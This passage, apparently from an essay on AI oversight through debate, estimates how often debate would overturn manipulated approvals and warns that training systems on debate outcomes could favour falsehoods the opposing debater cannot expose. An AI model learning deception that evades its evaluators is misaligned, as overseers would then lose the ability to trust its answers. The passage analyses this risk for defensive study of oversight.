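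The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often manipulated and sound approvals would be overturned. If manipulated approvals behaved like the experiment's confident wrong answers, and sound approvals like its hesitant right ones, a debate would overturn a third of the manipulated approvals and 12% of the sound ones. If 20% of approvals were manipulated before the debate, 16% of the surviving ones would be. A single adviser would leave the share almost unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because the wrong and right answers differed in confidence, and because not every mistake results from manipulation.

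These rates could also get worse once a company trains its systems on the outcome. If it rewards replies whose approval survives a debate, training will tend to favour falsehoods that the opposing debater can't expose, and $m$ will fall. The company might mistake this for an improvement, because more approvals would survive. To detect the change, it would have to keep mixing known errors into the evaluators' workload.
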